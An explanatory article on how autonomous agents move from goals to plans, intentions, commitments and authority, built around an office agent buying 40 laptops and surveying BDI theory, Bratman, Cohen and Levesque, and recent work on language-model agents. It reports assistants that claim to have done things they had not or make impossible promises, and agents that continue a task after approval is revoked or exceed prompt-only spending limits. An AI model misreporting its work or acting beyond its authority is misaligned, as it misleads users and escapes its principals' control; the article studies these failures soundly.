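# Goals, plans, commitments and authority in autonomous agents

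## The difference between a goal, a plan, an intention, a commitment and authority

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It is called autonomous if it works out which actions to take and in what order, instead of following a sequence that a programmer fixed beforehand. Autonomous agents can now read their users' e-mail, write and run programs, and make bank transfers. These actions affect other people, and judging them requires knowing more than the agent's goal. An agent can have a goal but no plan, have a good plan but not have decided to carry it out, or have decided to act but lack the right to do so. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have each studied some of the steps between a goal and a binding obligation, and they sometimes use different words for the same things.

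### An order for 40 laptops

Suppose an office has a software agent that must buy 40 laptops by 30 June, for at most $48,000, and only from suppliers on the office's approved list. Four suppliers have sent quotes.

| Supplier | Price each | Total | Delivery | On the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,150 | $46,000 | 20 June | yes |
| B | $1,050 | $42,000 | 5 July | yes |
| C | $1,100 | $44,000 | 25 June | no |
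| D | $1,180 | $47,200 | 10 June | yes |

Each day of earlier delivery is worth $120 to the office. The agent may negotiate an order of any size, but it may place orders only up to $10,000. The finance manager must approve the supplier, total and date for any larger order.

The *goal* is the state of affairs the agent is set to bring about, here 40 laptops in the office by 30 June. The goal does not determine which action to take, since more than one order would achieve it. A *constraint* is a condition that an option must meet to be considered, like the $48,000 ceiling or the approved list. A *preference*, like the one the $120 a day expresses, ranks outcomes or options.

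"Order 40 machines from A at $1,150" is a *candidate plan*, a course of action that would serve the goal but that the agent has not chosen. It is also an *admissible option* if it passes the constraints and fits what the agent already intends. The plan becomes an *intention* once the agent settles on it and will pursue it unless something makes the agent reconsider. Holding to that intention is *persistence*.

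The remaining terms involve a second party. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the office. Under the American Law Institute's legal definition of this relation, the principal agrees that the agent shall act for it and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) adopts this definition for a benchmark of AI agents. A *commitment* is an obligation that one party, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. If A accepts an order, A owes the office 40 laptops and the office owes A $46,000.

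An agent has *permission* to do something when it is allowed to do it. It has the *power to bind* a principal when it can change what the principal owes to others, for instance by accepting A's offer. An agent's *authority* is all the permissions and powers to bind that a principal or an institution has given it. The *delegation envelope* is the part of that authority consisting of actions the principal authorised in advance, which the agent can take without asking. The laptop agent's envelope consists of negotiating and placing orders of up to $10,000.

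In a *release*, the creditor, or someone entitled to act for the creditor, ends a commitment, as when A lets the office off the order. This is easy to confuse with a *revocation* of authority, as when the finance manager takes away the agent's right to place orders. After a revocation, the office still owes A for whatever the agent had properly ordered before.

### Five questions about one purchase

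We can ask five questions about any purchase: whether the office wants it, whether it would work, whether the agent has chosen it, whether anyone owes it to someone else, and whether the agent is allowed to make it. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

Suppose the agent has worked out two complete orders, one from A and one from D. Either would suit the office and arrive in time, but the agent hasn't chosen one. Each order is still only a plan, even if the form is filled in and the delivery address checked. A person who finds the form in the agent's files cannot tell from it whether the agent means to send it.

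Next, the agent chooses A before the finance manager has replied. It has made a choice but doesn't have permission to act on it, because $46,000 is well above its limit. An agent can also lose permission after receiving it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which the approver then revokes. The software, its destination and its specification don't change. If the agent continues, it completes the task without authority, and checking only whether the task was completed would not reveal this.

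The reverse happens when the finance manager approves A's offer while the agent is still waiting to hear whether D will lower its price. The agent may now place the order, but it has not chosen to, and the approval does not oblige it to. Most actions an agent is allowed to take are ones it has not chosen and has no obligation to take. If the spending limit were its only restriction, the laptop agent would be allowed to order $9,000 worth of office chairs that nobody asked for. For that reason, *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for systems in which agents delegate work to one another, checks separately whether the agent may perform an action and whether the action is relevant to the task. The person who starts the session declares the task in advance, and the declaration can narrow the agent's permissions but not widen them.

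Finally, suppose the manager approves, the agent orders from A, and A accepts. The next day D offers its machines at $1,080 each, still for 10 June. The office would now much rather buy from D, and the agent drops its plan to buy from A. But the office's promise still stands and A is still its creditor, because a debtor isn't released by changing its mind.

A debtor may even lack the matching goal from the start. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an airline that books 120 passengers on a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to each passenger but cannot have the goal of getting all 120 on board. It is not necessarily deceiving anyone, because it may have good evidence that no more than 100 will turn up. The opposite case, in which an agent pursues a goal that matters greatly to it without having promised anyone anything, is more common.

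### Two senses of "commitment"

Much of the literature would use "commitment" both for the agent that has settled on A and for the office that owes A money. The first usage, which involves no second party, is older in artificial intelligence. Singh recalls the "least-commitment" planning programs of the 1970s, which kept as many options open as possible for as long as possible. In those programs, an agent was committed to its own course of action, and the fewer commitments it had the better. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, a formal theory of intention, specifies how far an agent is committed to its goals by stating the conditions under which it can drop them. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, likewise write of an agent's commitment to its previous decisions.

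Castelfranchi (1995), in *Commitments*, argued that a social commitment is one agent's commitment to another, with entitlements and obligations attached, rather than an individual commitment that several agents share. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the First International Conference on Multiagent Systems, which also contain Rao and Georgeff's paper using "commitment" in the individual sense. The distinction is older, since Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, cites his own 1991 work for the claim that social commitments do not reduce to internal ones. In his later essay, Singh says that he had called the two P-commitment (for psychological) and S-commitment (for social), that AI researchers resisted the social kind, and that he was grateful for Castelfranchi's support.

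*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* goes some way towards defining social commitment in terms of psychological commitment. Its preliminary account of commitments between agents rests on one agent's intentions and its beliefs about the other's. Singh has several objections to accounts of this type. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer stands whether or not either of them believes that Bianca will deliver, and Alessia could complain if the camera never came. Mutual belief is also fragile. It requires each party to believe that the other believes, and so on without end, so a doubt at the hundredth level would end it, but nobody thinks that such a doubt frees Bianca from her commitment. And a friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets has violated his commitment, however sincerely he meant to come.

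According to Singh, he and Castelfranchi agree that social relations do not reduce to states of mind, but Castelfranchi ties a commitment more closely to the beliefs, goals and intentions that normally go with it. Singh's looser tie seems more workable for agents that deal with strangers. Supplier A can read the order it received but cannot inspect the workings of the office's agent. If those workings determined whether the office was committed, A could never be sure that it had a customer. Singh still grants that a debtor is more likely to fulfil a commitment when it has the matching goal.

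Both senses still appear together in recent work. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) uses both and helpfully distinguishes them by whether the commitment can be transferred from one agent to another. A hospital can transfer the duty to decide on a patient's enrolment in a trial from one physician to another as the rota changes, but it cannot transfer the first physician's intention, so the second has to form her own. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as a debt to a creditor, yet it lists Castelfranchi's paper among the works on persistence, which is hard to reconcile with that paper's argument.

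From here on, "commitment" means an obligation to another party. "Persistence" means that an agent keeps to its own plan, whatever term the literature uses for this.

### BDI agents and language-model agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its intentions separately from its beliefs about the world and from its desires, which may be many and may conflict. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, but Rao and Georgeff argue for the separate store from an engineering problem. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. The wind may change while the program is still computing a landing sequence, or after it has begun to act on one. Under classical decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, which takes time it may not have. An ordinary program would carry out its first choice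 even if that choice no longer made sense. A system that records its current choice can keep to it and reconsider only occasionally. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) still represents goals, plans and intentions as distinct items, so that a user can look up which goal an intention serves and which plan it specifies. Rao and Georgeff claimed only that separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions were necessary, not that they were enough, and none of these stores records what the agent owes or what it may do.

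Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines a language-model agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that fetches information or changes something. In the loop described in *Sapien* (2026), a control program called the harness gives the model its context, which contains the task and a history of tool calls with their results. The model replies with the next tool call or decides that the task is complete. After a call, the result is added to the history and the loop repeats. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model writes each call as text, in a prescribed format that names an action. To buy laptops, for example, it might write the name of an ordering function, followed by a supplier, a quantity and a price.

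Nothing in such an agent keeps these items separate. The goal arrives as text and the model writes out its plan as text before acting, in the workflow that *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) calls typical. A promise to a supplier is also text, and the manager's approval often is too. "We could buy from A", "I will buy from A", "we promise to buy from A" and "you may buy from A" can all appear in one context, next to an e-mail in which a supplier claims that the finance manager has already agreed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the model as mediating at run time among the user's intent, the operator's policy, credentials, memory and outside data. Several steps of planning and retrieval may separate the original request from the resulting action.

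A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what it has chosen. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that cut off the reasoning at successive points and measured which action the model would pick if it had to answer then. The model's preference changed six times on average, and at the median it settled for good about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find where the text announced a choice. The preference had settled before that point in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The answer a model would give if interrupted is perhaps not quite the same as a decision, but a passage that reads like open deliberation between options A and D may come after the model has in effect chosen.

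Permissions are also less exact for a language-model agent than in conventional software, which precisely defines what each user's role allows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* points out that the agent receives its authority through instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model instructed to act as a research analyst. The model may still be able to put together a valid order to a broker, because the instruction steers its behaviour without setting an enforceable limit. Having a tool that can place orders does not give it permission to place them. Similarly, if the laptop agent's $10,000 limit is stated only in the prompt, it holds only as long as the model follows it, because the ordering function may accept $46,000 as readily as $9,000.

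An assistant may promise something it has no way of doing. Tang and colleagues study assistants that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. They put 293 such requests, about half of them written from templates, to four small open-weight models. When the models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, 45.9% of the replies either promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they had not. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, though it also graded all the replies, including its own. Even with a tool that would have let it keep a promise, every model sometimes made the promise without calling the tool. Some empty promises concern other people, as when an assistant that cannot contact the staff says that a colleague will phone.

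The laptop agent could fail in each of these ways. It might write to D that it will confirm the order at nine the next morning, although nothing will start it at nine, or that the finance manager will sign by noon, although she has not seen the request. D may set aside 40 machines because of either message. The office may still owe D something even if the agent could not do what it wrote, just as the airline's passengers still had their tickets when there were too few seats. That depends on whether the agent had the power to bind the office, and on what such a message counts as between a buyer and a supplier.

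## How goals, preferences and constraints narrow the options

The laptop agent starts with a request and four quotes, and must narrow the quotes to a short list before it can choose one. The usual procedure is to state the goals, separate the constraints from the preferences, generate candidate plans, remove those that break a constraint, and rank the rest. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) uses a similar order in a general design for agents. When the agent has several possible goals, it checks which it can achieve, which the applicable norms allow, and which offers the greatest utility.

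### From four quotes to two

Sifakis divides goals into transient ones, which the agent can set aside once it has achieved them, and invariant ones, which it must respect the whole time. Having 40 laptops by 30 June is a transient goal, and keeping the office's spending within $48,000 is an invariant one. Checking only the final state could miss a violation of the spending limit. An agent that ordered from both A and D and then cancelled one order would end up within budget, but it would have had $93,200 of orders outstanding before the cancellation.

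Constraints exclude options, while preferences rank them. Rossi, Venable and Walsh, in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, use the example of buying a computer. A minimum screen size rules out every machine with a smaller screen, while a wish to spend as little as possible only moves expensive machines down the list. Researchers also call such a preference a *soft constraint*, and a condition that excludes options a *hard constraint*. Below, "constraint" alone means a hard one.

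Many planning programs read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In earlier versions of PDDL, a plan was valid only if it met every goal, as Green explains in *PDDL 3.0*. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed soft goals and soft constraints for problems that have many solutions, or more goals than any one plan can achieve. The user sets a penalty for each soft goal that a plan fails to meet. In an example on planning.wiki, a delivery plan incurs a penalty of 10 if it does not visit London before Glasgow, and 5 if the lorry does not end up at its depot. If no plan can do both, the planner will leave the lorry somewhere else, because that penalty is smaller.

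The laptop request contains three constraints (the deadline, the $48,000 ceiling and the approved list) and one trade-off, between price and speed. Leaving split orders aside, there are four candidate plans, one for each supplier. B would miss the deadline by five days. C would deliver in time for $2,000 less than A, but it is not on the approved list. A and D remain, and both cost less than $48,000. The $10,000 limit on the agent's own orders rules out neither, since the finance manager can approve larger orders.

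D costs $1,200 more than A and delivers ten days earlier. At $120 a day, those ten days are worth $1,200, so the two orders tie and the agent has to choose between them some other way. At $119 a day A would be ahead by $10, and at $121 D would be. An office that put speed strictly above price would get D, and one that put price first would get A. Even if one plan ranked first, the agent would still have to decide to carry it out.

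### Conflicting desires and consistent goals

People often want things they cannot have together. Suppose the office would like its laptops in June, from an approved supplier, at no more than $1,100 each. Only suppliers B and C charge that little, but B would deliver late and C is not approved. The office can still want all three things, but the agent cannot place an order that satisfies them all.

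Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, therefore allow an agent's desires to conflict but not its goals. In their theory, goals are desires that the agent has chosen and believes it can achieve, and they must be consistent with one another. The formal model represents these goals by a set of possible worlds, and the agent has a goal if it is true in every world in the set. No world can contain two contradictory outcomes, so an agent with contradictory goals would have an empty set. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set, so the agent would have every goal at once, including the goal of buying no laptops, and its goals could not guide its choice.

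An agent's goals can be consistent without including everything it expects to follow from them. In Rao and Georgeff's example, someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts can have the goal of getting it filled without having pain as a goal. The laptop agent may likewise expect to spend $46,000 without having that as a goal, so it has no reason to turn down a discount.

*Rational Agents* (Khan, 2018) gives a rule for deciding which desires to act on. The agent ranks them by priority and keeps the highest ones that are consistent with each other and with what it knows. If the deadline comes first, then the approved list, then the $1,100 limit, the agent keeps the deadline and the approved list and gives up the price limit. If the price limit comes before the approved list, the agent gives up the approved list instead and buys from supplier C. The choice of supplier therefore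 depends on an order of priority that the office may never have thought about.

Many BDI programs could not make this check because they typically kept no explicit record of desires or goals, as Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002) pointed out in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*. They added a record for a simple class of desires, and in their experiments keeping the goals consistent added no significant overhead. According to Khan, newer languages that do record goals still ignore the agent's other intentions when they select a plan for one goal, so the plan may make one of those intentions impossible. If the laptop agent already intended to spend $3,000 of the same budget on docking stations, an order from either A or D would leave too little money for the docking stations.

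### How an AgentSpeak program picks a plan

AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, does its narrowing in a few simple steps. The programmer writes a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a *context* (a condition that must hold according to the agent's beliefs) and a list of steps. A small library for the laptop agent might look like this:

| Triggering event | Context | Steps |
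|---|---|---|
| New goal: obtain laptops | The storeroom has enough of them | Take them from the storeroom |
| New goal: obtain laptops | An approved supplier can deliver on time and within budget | Prepare an order and ask for approval |
| A supplier changes its quote | The office has no order with that supplier | Update the list of quotes |

The request creates the event "new goal: obtain laptops". The storeroom plan and the ordering plan are *relevant* because they have that event as their trigger. The plan for changed quotes is not. The program then compares the relevant plans' contexts with its beliefs. The storeroom is empty, so only the ordering plan is *applicable*, with either A or D as the supplier.

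A separate selection function then picks one of the applicable options. AgentSpeak does not specify how this function works. In the most widely used interpreter, the default function takes the first applicable plan in the library, but the programmer can replace it. Taking the first option would break the tie between A and D, but if A came first, the function would pick A even if D had cut its price to $1,080. To rank the options, the programmer has to write a function that compares costs and dates.

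The contexts exclude only what the programmer thought to exclude. If she had left out the word "approved", the ordering plan would also be applicable with C. The contexts also refer only to the agent's beliefs, not to its other intentions, so the program could start an order that uses up the money for the docking stations. A goal in AgentSpeak is an event that triggers a plan, and it doesn't describe what result would count as success. Once the plan has finished all its steps, the program treats the goal as achieved, even if the laptops never arrived.

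### Filtering new options against existing plans

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for an agent that does compare new options with its existing plans. The world may change while an agent is still weighing its options, as in the air-traffic example, so the paper proposes using the agent's existing plans to limit how much it needs to think about.

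In this design, new options come from two components. A *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to complete an unfinished plan. For example, if the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner may propose going to the library or the bookshop. An *opportunity analyser* proposes options when the surroundings change. A *compatibility filter* then removes any option that is inconsistent with the agent's existing plans. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and produces new intentions.

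How many options the filter removes depends on how detailed the existing plans are. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since a credit card will do. The filter must also use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might, for instance, check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a filter using so little computation will make mistakes. They call it "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

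An agent with only this filter would ignore an excellent offer that conflicted with its plans. A *filter override mechanism* therefore runs in parallel and checks options against a set of conditions. If an option fails the filter but meets one of these conditions, the agent deliberates about whether to change its plan, and may well decide to keep it. The filter and the override can combine in four ways.

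| Passes the filter | Triggers the override | What the agent does | When this is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Considers the option | The filter is leaky and the option conflicts with a plan |
| Yes | Yes | Considers the option; the override makes no difference | The filter is leaky and the option conflicts with a plan |
| No | Yes | Weighs the option against the existing plan | The agent keeps its plan, or gains less by changing it than the deliberation cost |
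| No | No | Drops the option without deliberating | Changing the plan would have gained more than the deliberation cost |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan for an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. Suppose the laptop agent has settled on A, reconsidering costs the office $200 in staff time, and the override requires an offer at least $500 better than A's. If D cuts its price to $1,080, its offer becomes $4,000 better, and the agent is right to reconsider. If D cuts its price by only $10, to $1,170, its offer is $400 better, so the agent ignores it and the office misses a net gain of $200. Lowering the threshold to $100 would make the agent consider that offer, but the office would also spend $200 on reconsidering when an offer is only $120 better.

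A threshold of $200 avoids both mistakes here only because the agent can tell the gain from the price alone. If D's machines also had a different warranty and processor, the agent would have to do the work it was trying to avoid just to find out how much better they were. Bratman and colleagues conclude that no design can avoid every mistake. They add that if an agent deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, its designer could have it skip the deliberation and accept the new option at once.

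"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of a robot called Rosie, which sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing the picture tube. If Rosie arrives and finds that only the contrast is off, it should reconsider, because turning up the contrast is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than it is worth. A designer might reasonably make Rosie reconsider whenever tubes are expensive and keep to its plan whenever the available tubes are nearly the same. Either policy will sometimes be wrong, and reducing needless reconsideration makes Rosie miss better options more often. Researchers later measured this trade-off in simulations.

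### Planners without goals of their own

The part of a system that produces plans need not have any goals. Google Maps finds a route to whatever destination the user enters, and a PDDL planner likewise takes its goal from the problem file. Such a planner works like a mathematical function that takes a goal and a description of the situation and returns a course of action. The laptop agent could send the request and the quotes to a planner like this and get back A and D.

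A planner with no access to the ordering system cannot carry out a bad plan, and a person can inspect its list first. But it applies only the constraints it receives. If the office sends the prices, the dates and the $120 rate but forgets the approved list, C comes out $1,400 ahead of both A and D, even though the planner has made no error. Sifakis makes a related point about models that predict how the world will change. Such a model might predict the outcome of each possible order, but it cannot rank those outcomes, so the preferences have to come from somewhere else.

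It is unclear whether a very capable, general planner could have no goals of its own. People can plan for aims they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in so as to fit better locks. But developers might find it hard to build a system that plans well on any subject without also giving it goals of its own, and some might build in a motive deliberately.

A biased planner would be hard to detect from its output. If the planner's maker took a commission from supplier A, and the planner left out supplier D, the office would see a list with one supplier, just as it would if D had never sent a quote. Someone can check the list by hand when there are only four quotes, but with 4,000 the office could lower D's price in a test run and see whether D appeared.

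### When someone records a requirement wrongly

The procedure depends on sorting the requirements correctly. If someone records a constraint as a preference, the agent may break it when doing so saves enough money. Suppose the agent treats the deadline as one more reason to prefer early delivery, at the usual $120 a day. B is $4,000 cheaper than A and arrives 15 days later, which counts as a loss of $1,800. B therefore comes out $2,200 ahead, so the agent chooses it and the office has no laptops on 30 June. A penalty for missing the deadline would prevent this only if it were more than $2,200. If B's price then fell by another $50 per machine, the penalty would have to be more than $4,200. Recording the deadline as a constraint excludes B however low its price is.

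Sifakis's design treats norms both as constraints and as preferences. He writes that running a red light is "off the table" for a self-driving car, which makes the traffic rule a constraint. Elsewhere he describes breaking a norm as a trade-off between better performance and a possible sanction, which makes the norm a preference. Each treatment suits some norms. A company may sensibly regard a late-payment fee as the price of paying late. But if the office keeps its approved list for security reasons, C may not go outside the list, however big the discount.

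The opposite error is to record a preference as a constraint. If the agent treats the wish for $1,100 laptops as a constraint, A and D fail on price, B on the date and C on approval, so no option is left. *Modelling Soft Constraints*, a survey, calls such problems over-constrained and says that researchers first proposed soft constraints to deal with them.

The error is harder to notice when one option survives than when none do, because an empty list at least shows that something is wrong. Suppose someone writes "by 15 June" only because earlier is better. Only D can deliver by then, so the agent picks D and nobody hears about A. If D raised its price to $1,200 a machine, the most the budget allows, the agent would still pick it. The office would then pay $2,000 more than A charges to get the machines ten days earlier, which is worth $1,200 to it.

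Finally, a request may be too vague to yield either constraints or preferences. "Get some decent laptops soon, and don't spend too much" includes no deadline that would exclude B and no rate for trading money against time. The office might be able to add only that cheaper and earlier are better. *Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues) presents a method for such qualitative preferences. It finds the options that meet the hard constraints and that no other such option beats. Given the approved list but no deadline, A, B and D would all remain, because each is cheaper or earlier than each of the others.

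The agent can then ask for more information, which Rossi and colleagues discuss as preference elicitation. The answer to "Is 5 July too late?" determines whether B stays on the list. The answer to "How much is a day worth?" separates A from D, unless it is exactly $120. If nobody replies, the agent has to guess, and it should tell the finance manager what it guessed when it asks her to approve the order. Otherwise she may approve buying from A for $46,000 without knowing that B would have supplied 40 laptops for $4,000 less on 5 July.

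## When a candidate plan becomes an intention

The laptop agent still has to choose between A and D, which are equally good. It can compare them repeatedly without deciding. Philosophers disagree about what a decision would add. Some think an intention is just a strong enough desire combined with a suitable belief, or a judgement that one option is best. Others, following Bratman, think it is a separate state, which an agent's desires and beliefs do not fully determine.

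### Intention as desire and belief

In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) defends a definition of intention. A person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that acting in a certain way in a certain situation would make it more likely, and would start acting without further reasoning upon believing that the situation had arrived. The last condition excludes someone who wants something and knows how to get it but has not yet connected the desire with that knowledge.

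Sinhababu calculates the motivational force of a desire and belief by multiplying the strength of the desire by the increase in the probability of satisfying it. If a desire has a strength of 100 and an action raises the chance of satisfying it from 20% to 70%, the force is 50. An opposing force of 60 would prevent the action, so the person would not intend it. On this account, a basketball player who throws from behind the halfway line in the last second intends the ball to go in, even though he expects to miss.

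An expected-utility maximiser seems to need even less. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If D raised its price by a dollar, such an agent would order from A. Calling that choice an intention would only describe what the agent was about to do.

The tie between A and D is harder for these accounts. The two desire-belief pairs have equal force, so on Sinhababu's definition the agent intends neither order until something makes one pair stronger. An agent that takes the first option on its list, as AgentSpeak's default function does, needs no memory of its choice because it gets A every time. But an agent that picks at random could pick A on Monday and be about to ask the finance manager for approval, then calculate again on Tuesday and pick D.

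Sometimes taking the first step towards an option gives the agent enough reason to continue with it. If each new request to the manager costs $50 in staff time, A is $50 ahead once the agent has asked her to approve it. Before making the request, the agent has no reason to stay with A unless it records its choice, and such a record is already much like an intention. The agent could instead work out in advance what to do in every possible situation, including how to break each tie, but agents such as the air-traffic system often don't have time for that much computation.

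A defender of the desire-belief view might reply that choosing A changes the agent's desires. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* describes Robert Audi's account, on which someone who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else. If desires provide reasons, she has a very good reason to mow it, which would explain why it makes sense to act on a past decision. But an agent that tosses a coin and gets A has learned nothing in A's favour, and it is odd to attribute a stronger desire for A to it just to make the theory work. Mintoff regards it as an open question whether intentions reduce to desires, preferences and beliefs.

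Donald Davidson originally explained intentional action as action caused by a desire and a belief, with no separate state of intention. By 1978 he saw that this explanation left out what he called pure intending, in which a person intends to do something but has taken no step towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book.

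Davidson then proposed that an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of an action. "A is cheap" supports buying from A in one respect, while "A is the one to buy from" is all-out. This account also has trouble with the tie between A and D. If the judgement is that no supplier is better than A, the agent judges the same of D and so intends both orders. If it is that A is better than every other supplier, the agent cannot make that judgement about either A or D. People also fail to intend what they judge best, as when a writer thinks he should work on his book but settles down to watch television.

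### Bratman's planning theory

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from plans for the future. People often settle on a plan in advance, and sometimes choose between conflicting options that attract them equally. Bratman developed the theory at length in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

On this theory, an intention to buy from A would change how the agent reasons later. The agent would treat the choice of supplier as settled and stop comparing. It would have to work out the means, such as getting the manager's approval and finding room for 40 boxes on 20 June. It would also rule out incompatible options, as the compatibility filter does, so it could not plan to spend the same money at D.

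Desires may conflict, but Bratman requires a person's intentions to be *strongly consistent*, which means that she could carry them all out together in a world where her beliefs are true. He requires this because people use intentions to coordinate their activities over time and with other people, and they cannot coordinate around a plan they believe to be impossible.

Bratman's theory deals with the tie more easily than the desire-belief view. The agent can toss a coin, settle on A and plan accordingly, while still thinking that D is just as good. However, the theory does not provide a way to break the tie, and settling on a plan does not determine when to act on it. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on AI assistants, points out that an agent may leave a standing intention dormant, or defer it, until the situation requires action.

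Some philosophers reject both positions. *Disjunctivism about Intending* denies that intending is a mental state. It holds that someone who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or trying and failing to do it, and that the two cases share no underlying state. An account based on action has more difficulty with an agent that has chosen A and is only waiting for approval.

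Sinhababu limits his claim to human beings. He accepts that engineers could build artificial agents whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires, which is what the designers of BDI agents set out to do. Whether an artificial agent should have a separate store of intentions therefore depends on whether the store helps it plan, not on the dispute about human psychology.

### Trying to hit two targets

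Bratman's best-known example concerns the relation between intending to do something and doing it intentionally. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying in each to guide a missile into a target. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this and plays both anyway, because he thinks the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

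Playing both games is sensible because it improves his chance of the reward. If each shot has an independent 30% chance of success, playing one game gives him a 30% chance of the reward. Playing both gives him a 42% chance of hitting exactly one target and a 9% chance of a shutdown.

Suppose he hits target 1 by skill, in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do it, he would have to have intended to hit target 1. He was trying equally hard to hit target 2, so he would have to have intended that as well. But he knew he could not hit both, so the two intentions together would be inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would be irrational. Since he is not irrational, Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that, provided he intends something.

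Sinhababu's definition appears to give a different answer. The player wants to hit each target, believes that aiming at it will help, and is moved to aim, so by this definition he intends to hit both. A defender of the definition could accept this and deny that intentions must be consistent, pointing out that the basketball player also intends something he does not expect. But that would weaken the contrast between intentions and desires, and so make intentions less useful in planning.

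The case matters for software because an agent may sensibly pursue two incompatible outcomes for a while. The laptop agent can ask both A and D for a discount without intending to buy from both. A program that recorded each request as an intention to buy, and then enforced consistency, would have to abandon one request for no good reason.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned much of Bratman's theory into formal logic in 1990. By "commitment" they mean persistence. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out their definition and propose repairs to it. The definition has three steps:

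1. An agent has an *achievement goal* if it believes that something is not yet true and chooses that it should become true later. "Chooses" here means that it comes true in every possible future that the agent is aiming at.
2. An achievement goal is a *persistent goal* if the agent will not drop it before believing either that it has been achieved or that it never will be.
3. An agent *intends an action* if it has a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it.

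In symbols, where *x* is the agent and *p* is the outcome, the persistent goal is:

P-GOAL(x, p) = CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BELIEVE(x, not p) ∧ BEFORE[BELIEVE(x, p) ∨ BELIEVE(x, never p), not CHOOSE(x, LATER p)]

The part that begins with BEFORE expresses persistence. One of the two beliefs must come before the agent stops choosing *p*.

The belief in the third step excludes accidents. If a software fault turned the agent's draft order to D into a real one, the agent would not have fulfilled an intention to order from D, because it never believed that it was about to. Cohen and Levesque also define intending an outcome, which requires the agent to bring the outcome about by its own action. If another office donated 40 laptops, the agent's goal would be met, but it would not have fulfilled its intention to obtain them itself.

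Under the strict definition, the agent would have to keep buying laptops even after the office had decided to close. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque therefore add an optional escape condition, which lets an agent hold an intention relative to other beliefs, intentions or goals. The agent could then intend to buy laptops only as long as it believes the office wants them. Designers still have to decide how readily an agent should give up an intention.

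Singh identified three faults in the theory in 1992. One is that it implies some goals will come true without any effort by the agent. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal for ever. Suppose the laptop agent has a persistent goal that the manager approve A, never comes to think this impossible, and is never wrong when it believes that she has approved. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only when it believes that she has approved. The logic therefore implies that she will approve, even if the agent never asks her. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever.

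Another fault is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. After the laptop agent sends the manager a reminder, it believes that it has just sent one, so it cannot have the persistent goal of having just sent one. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected result to each action. For example, a lumberjack who swings the axe again intends a deeper cut than the last swing made.

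Singh also objected that an agent with several intentions would have to know in advance how to fit all their steps together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes that what it is now doing will succeed. The laptop agent can weakly intend to buy from A before it knows how to get approval. But strong intention is too demanding, because someone trying to hit a single target is surely acting on an intention even if he doubts that he will hit it.

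### Foreseen side effects

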